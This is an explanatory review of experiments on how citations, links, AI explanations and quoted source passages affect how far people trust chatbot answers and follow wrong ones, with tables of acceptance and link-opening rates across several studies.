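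*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 evaluation in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made statements that their sources did not support. But when Kim and colleagues collected sources from the search engine Perplexity for 12 factual questions in the summer of 2024, every page was real and relevant, and the pages tended to be accurate. These samples are small and more than two years old, so they don't reliably show how often today's chatbots cite a page that doesn't support the answer.

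Readers can also open a good source and still miss the error in an AI's answer. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One person accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then saw from the sources that ChatGPT had the wrong board size. When people checked sources, they overcame a ChatGPT mistake in seven cases and still accepted a mistake in four.

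### Good sources under right and wrong answers

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 US adults eight questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictional chatbot called Theta, and half the replies were wrong. Some replies contained only the answer, while others added an explanation, three links or both. The explanations were the supporting details that chatbots normally give, which may not reflect how the system reached its answer.

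| Theta's reply contained | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The gaps in the first two rows are negative because the researchers chose hard questions, on which the wrong answer often sounded more plausible than the right one.

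Explanations made people follow Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Links made them follow fewer wrong answers and more right ones, though the increase for right answers could be chance. The effect of links differed significantly between right and wrong answers, so links helped people tell the two apart, which AI labels have not done. The improvement was modest, since people who saw links without an explanation still followed 68% of the wrong answers.

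The links also made wrong answers look better. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, and their rating of how well the reply justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90. In their written comments, 45 people said they went against Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. Others said sources made a reply more credible, and 29 said they had rejected an answer because it had none.

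People opened a link in 26% of the replies that had links, and 189 of the 308 people never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not and 20% for people who saw no links. Opening the link may not explain the whole difference, because people who open links may be more careful or may already doubt the answer.

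Even after opening a source, people got 63% of these questions wrong. The pages were mostly accurate, but they did not always state the answer outright. Checking the claim about Brazil could mean finding two population figures on different pages and dividing one by the other.

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so readers could spot the error without checking a source. One gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half, but concluded that it was more than two thirds. People still followed 70% of these wrong answers, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions may not have caused this difference, because they arose naturally on three particular questions that may have differed from the others in other ways.

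### Links that nobody opens

Links can raise trust in an answer even when nobody opens them. In spring 2024, Li and Aral had 4,927 US adults rate Google's answers to the nine questions. Everyone saw the same text, but only some saw it with links. Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. These effects are small, but the AI label's effect was no larger. People told that the same text was an ordinary search result, not created by AI, trusted it only 0.04 points more, and that difference disappeared in a stricter statistical test.

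For seven of the questions, Li and Aral sometimes replaced one link with a bad one, which was broken on five questions and irrelevant on two. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which chance could explain. The other links in each answer still worked, so this result doesn't fully support their conclusion that links raise trust even when invalid. People evidently overlooked one bad link among good ones, but they might react differently if every link were bad.

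In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people type ten questions of their own and rate their trust in ChatGPT's short replies from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations and others saw one or five. The citations were either all relevant or all irrelevant, with the irrelevant web pages picked at random from those for other participants' questions. Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so the four extra citations made almost no difference.

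After adjustment for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only about 0.13. The smaller rise could easily be chance, although Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust. They also treat each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

The gap between relevant and random citations is hard to explain too. Each citation appeared as a number, and people could tell it was irrelevant only by hovering over it to see the web address. They did this for about 10% of the answers with citations. If irrelevant citations lowered trust only when people checked them, they would have to lower it by nearly three points to produce the gap, yet the answers with random citations that people checked still averaged 7.55. The people who saw random citations may have been less trusting to begin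 with. In that case, citations that people don't check might raise trust about equally whether or not they are relevant.

People didn't have to choose an answer in either experiment, so the results show that links can raise trust, but not that bad links make people follow more wrong answers. Showing sources also doesn't always change how people judge a reply. In the experiment that compared source icons with confidence displays, the icons, which people could not click, barely changed how accurate a reply seemed.

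Li and Aral also tested a display that highlighted statements in green if Google had found similar content online, and in orange if it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. They report that trust fell whether answers had both colours or only orange, but it was 0.34 points lower with only orange. If the two versions were about equally common, the orange-only answers account for nearly all of the average fall. Some loss of trust was reasonable, because the researchers had used orange to mark claims that conflicted with evidence they had found.

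### Getting people to read the source

Far more people read sources when the text is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims with help from an AI, which gave a verdict on each claim and a percentage for its certainty. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open two evidence documents for each claim in the same window, and 64% opened both for every claim. Only three people never opened any.

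Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. That gap of almost 38 points is much larger than the 5 points for links in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks were different. Participants could see how certain the AI was, and if they doubted a verdict, they could choose to "do more research" instead of committing to an answer. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped.

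Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Of these, 55% to 57% opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those without an explanation, but they did not use wrong verdicts significantly more often. These explanations quoted the documents and related them to the verdict, which may have made mistakes easier to spot than in Theta's.

Displayed evidence can also be a superficial sign of quality. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources and told participants to consider the sources reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to work out where a document came from, and some found documents more credible when they contained statistics.

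A button can also encourage checking. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Liao and Sundar (2026) had 477 people ask a health question to a chatbot that always gave false information. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the chatbot's style was more conversational.

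Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the reply. Clicking it was compulsory for some of them and optional for the rest, of whom nearly half clicked it. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Since all the information was false, the experiment cannot show whether people who checked a true answer would have kept trusting it.

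| Experiment | What people could open | How often they did |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged medical answers (2024) | Links to sources | About 7% |
| Ding and colleagues | A web address, by moving the mouse | 10% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Links to sources | 26% of replies |
| Liao and Sundar | An optional checking button | Nearly half of participants |
| Warren and colleagues | Documents in the same window | 64% of participants opened both every time |

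These figures count different things, and the tasks differed, so convenience may not explain all of the variation. Warren and colleagues, who give the figure for hedged medical answers, suggest that participants may also have felt fact-checking was more important than answering general questions. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud sessions, participants opened sources 64% of the time, perhaps partly because they were being observed. All of these people were study participants, usually paid, and most were asked to judge answers. People who just want an answer at home probably open fewer sources.

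People who distrust an answer are the most likely to check it. Ding and colleagues found lower trust in answers that people had checked, and Warren and colleagues found that people with less trust in the AI used the evidence more. Optional citations may therefore be least helpful to people who see no reason to doubt a wrong answer, even though they need them most. Requiring everyone to check would reach these people, but it would also delay everyone whose answer was right.

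### Original passages and AI explanations

A chatbot can quote the relevant part of a source or explain in its own words why the source supports the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared quotes, explanations and the complete document in an experiment with 162 people. Participants checked details, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the details were wrong.

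One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, chosen by a standard search method based on shared words. A third saw an explanation from what the researchers described as a different AI checking the answer. They had actually instructed the AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Average time (seconds) |
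|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 25 |

The acceptance rates in the table are calculated from the overall figures Irons and colleagues published, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The times cover only correct judgements.

People who saw the AI explanation were fastest and accepted nearly every right answer, but they also accepted well over half of the wrong ones. This problem did not clearly show in overall accuracy, which was 86% with the article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with the explanation. These differences were not statistically significant. People who saw the explanation trusted it no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the article group and 4.3 for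 the paragraph group).

People took less time with the paragraphs than with the full article and caught at least as many errors, but they also rejected more right answers. A short extract can leave out something the reader needs. For simple answers, such as a location, the kind of support made no detectable difference to how accurately people judged them. For lists and summaries, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the AI explanation, and probably somewhat more accurate than with the paragraphs.

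Irons and colleagues left out articles for which people had barely opened the supporting material. Their results therefore apply to people who look at the support, and would overstate the benefit across everyone who is offered it. The participants were members of the public, and people who check data for a living might be less ready to accept an explanation.

### When citations reduce overreliance

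Citations are most likely to reduce overreliance when readers can see a short, accurate passage that bears directly on the answer. A list of links leaves readers to find that passage themselves. Blanchard and colleagues draw a similar distinction between sources, which make an answer easier to check, and explanations, which can make it feel complete without making it any easier to check. Even a quoted passage can mislead, because a system can quote selectively and readers of a long document may not notice.

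It is reasonable to infer that citations are most likely to increase overreliance when they look respectable, do not support the answer and go unread, but these experiments did not test this directly. Kim and colleagues measured which answers people chose but used only good sources. Li and Aral, and Ding and colleagues, used bad sources but measured trust rather than people's choices. To settle the question, an experiment would have to vary both whether the answer is right and whether the cited page supports it, and record which answers people follow.

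Whether a chatbot should add an explanation to its links depends partly on how often it is right. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where Theta was right half the time, people got slightly more questions right with links alone (53%) than with links and an explanation (51%). If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would get 69% right with links alone and 74% with both. They would do better with links alone only if the chatbot was right less than about 57% of the time.

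Links alone may still be the better choice where a wrong answer could be dangerous, since people followed 68% of the wrong answers that came with only links and 77% of those that came with links and an explanation.
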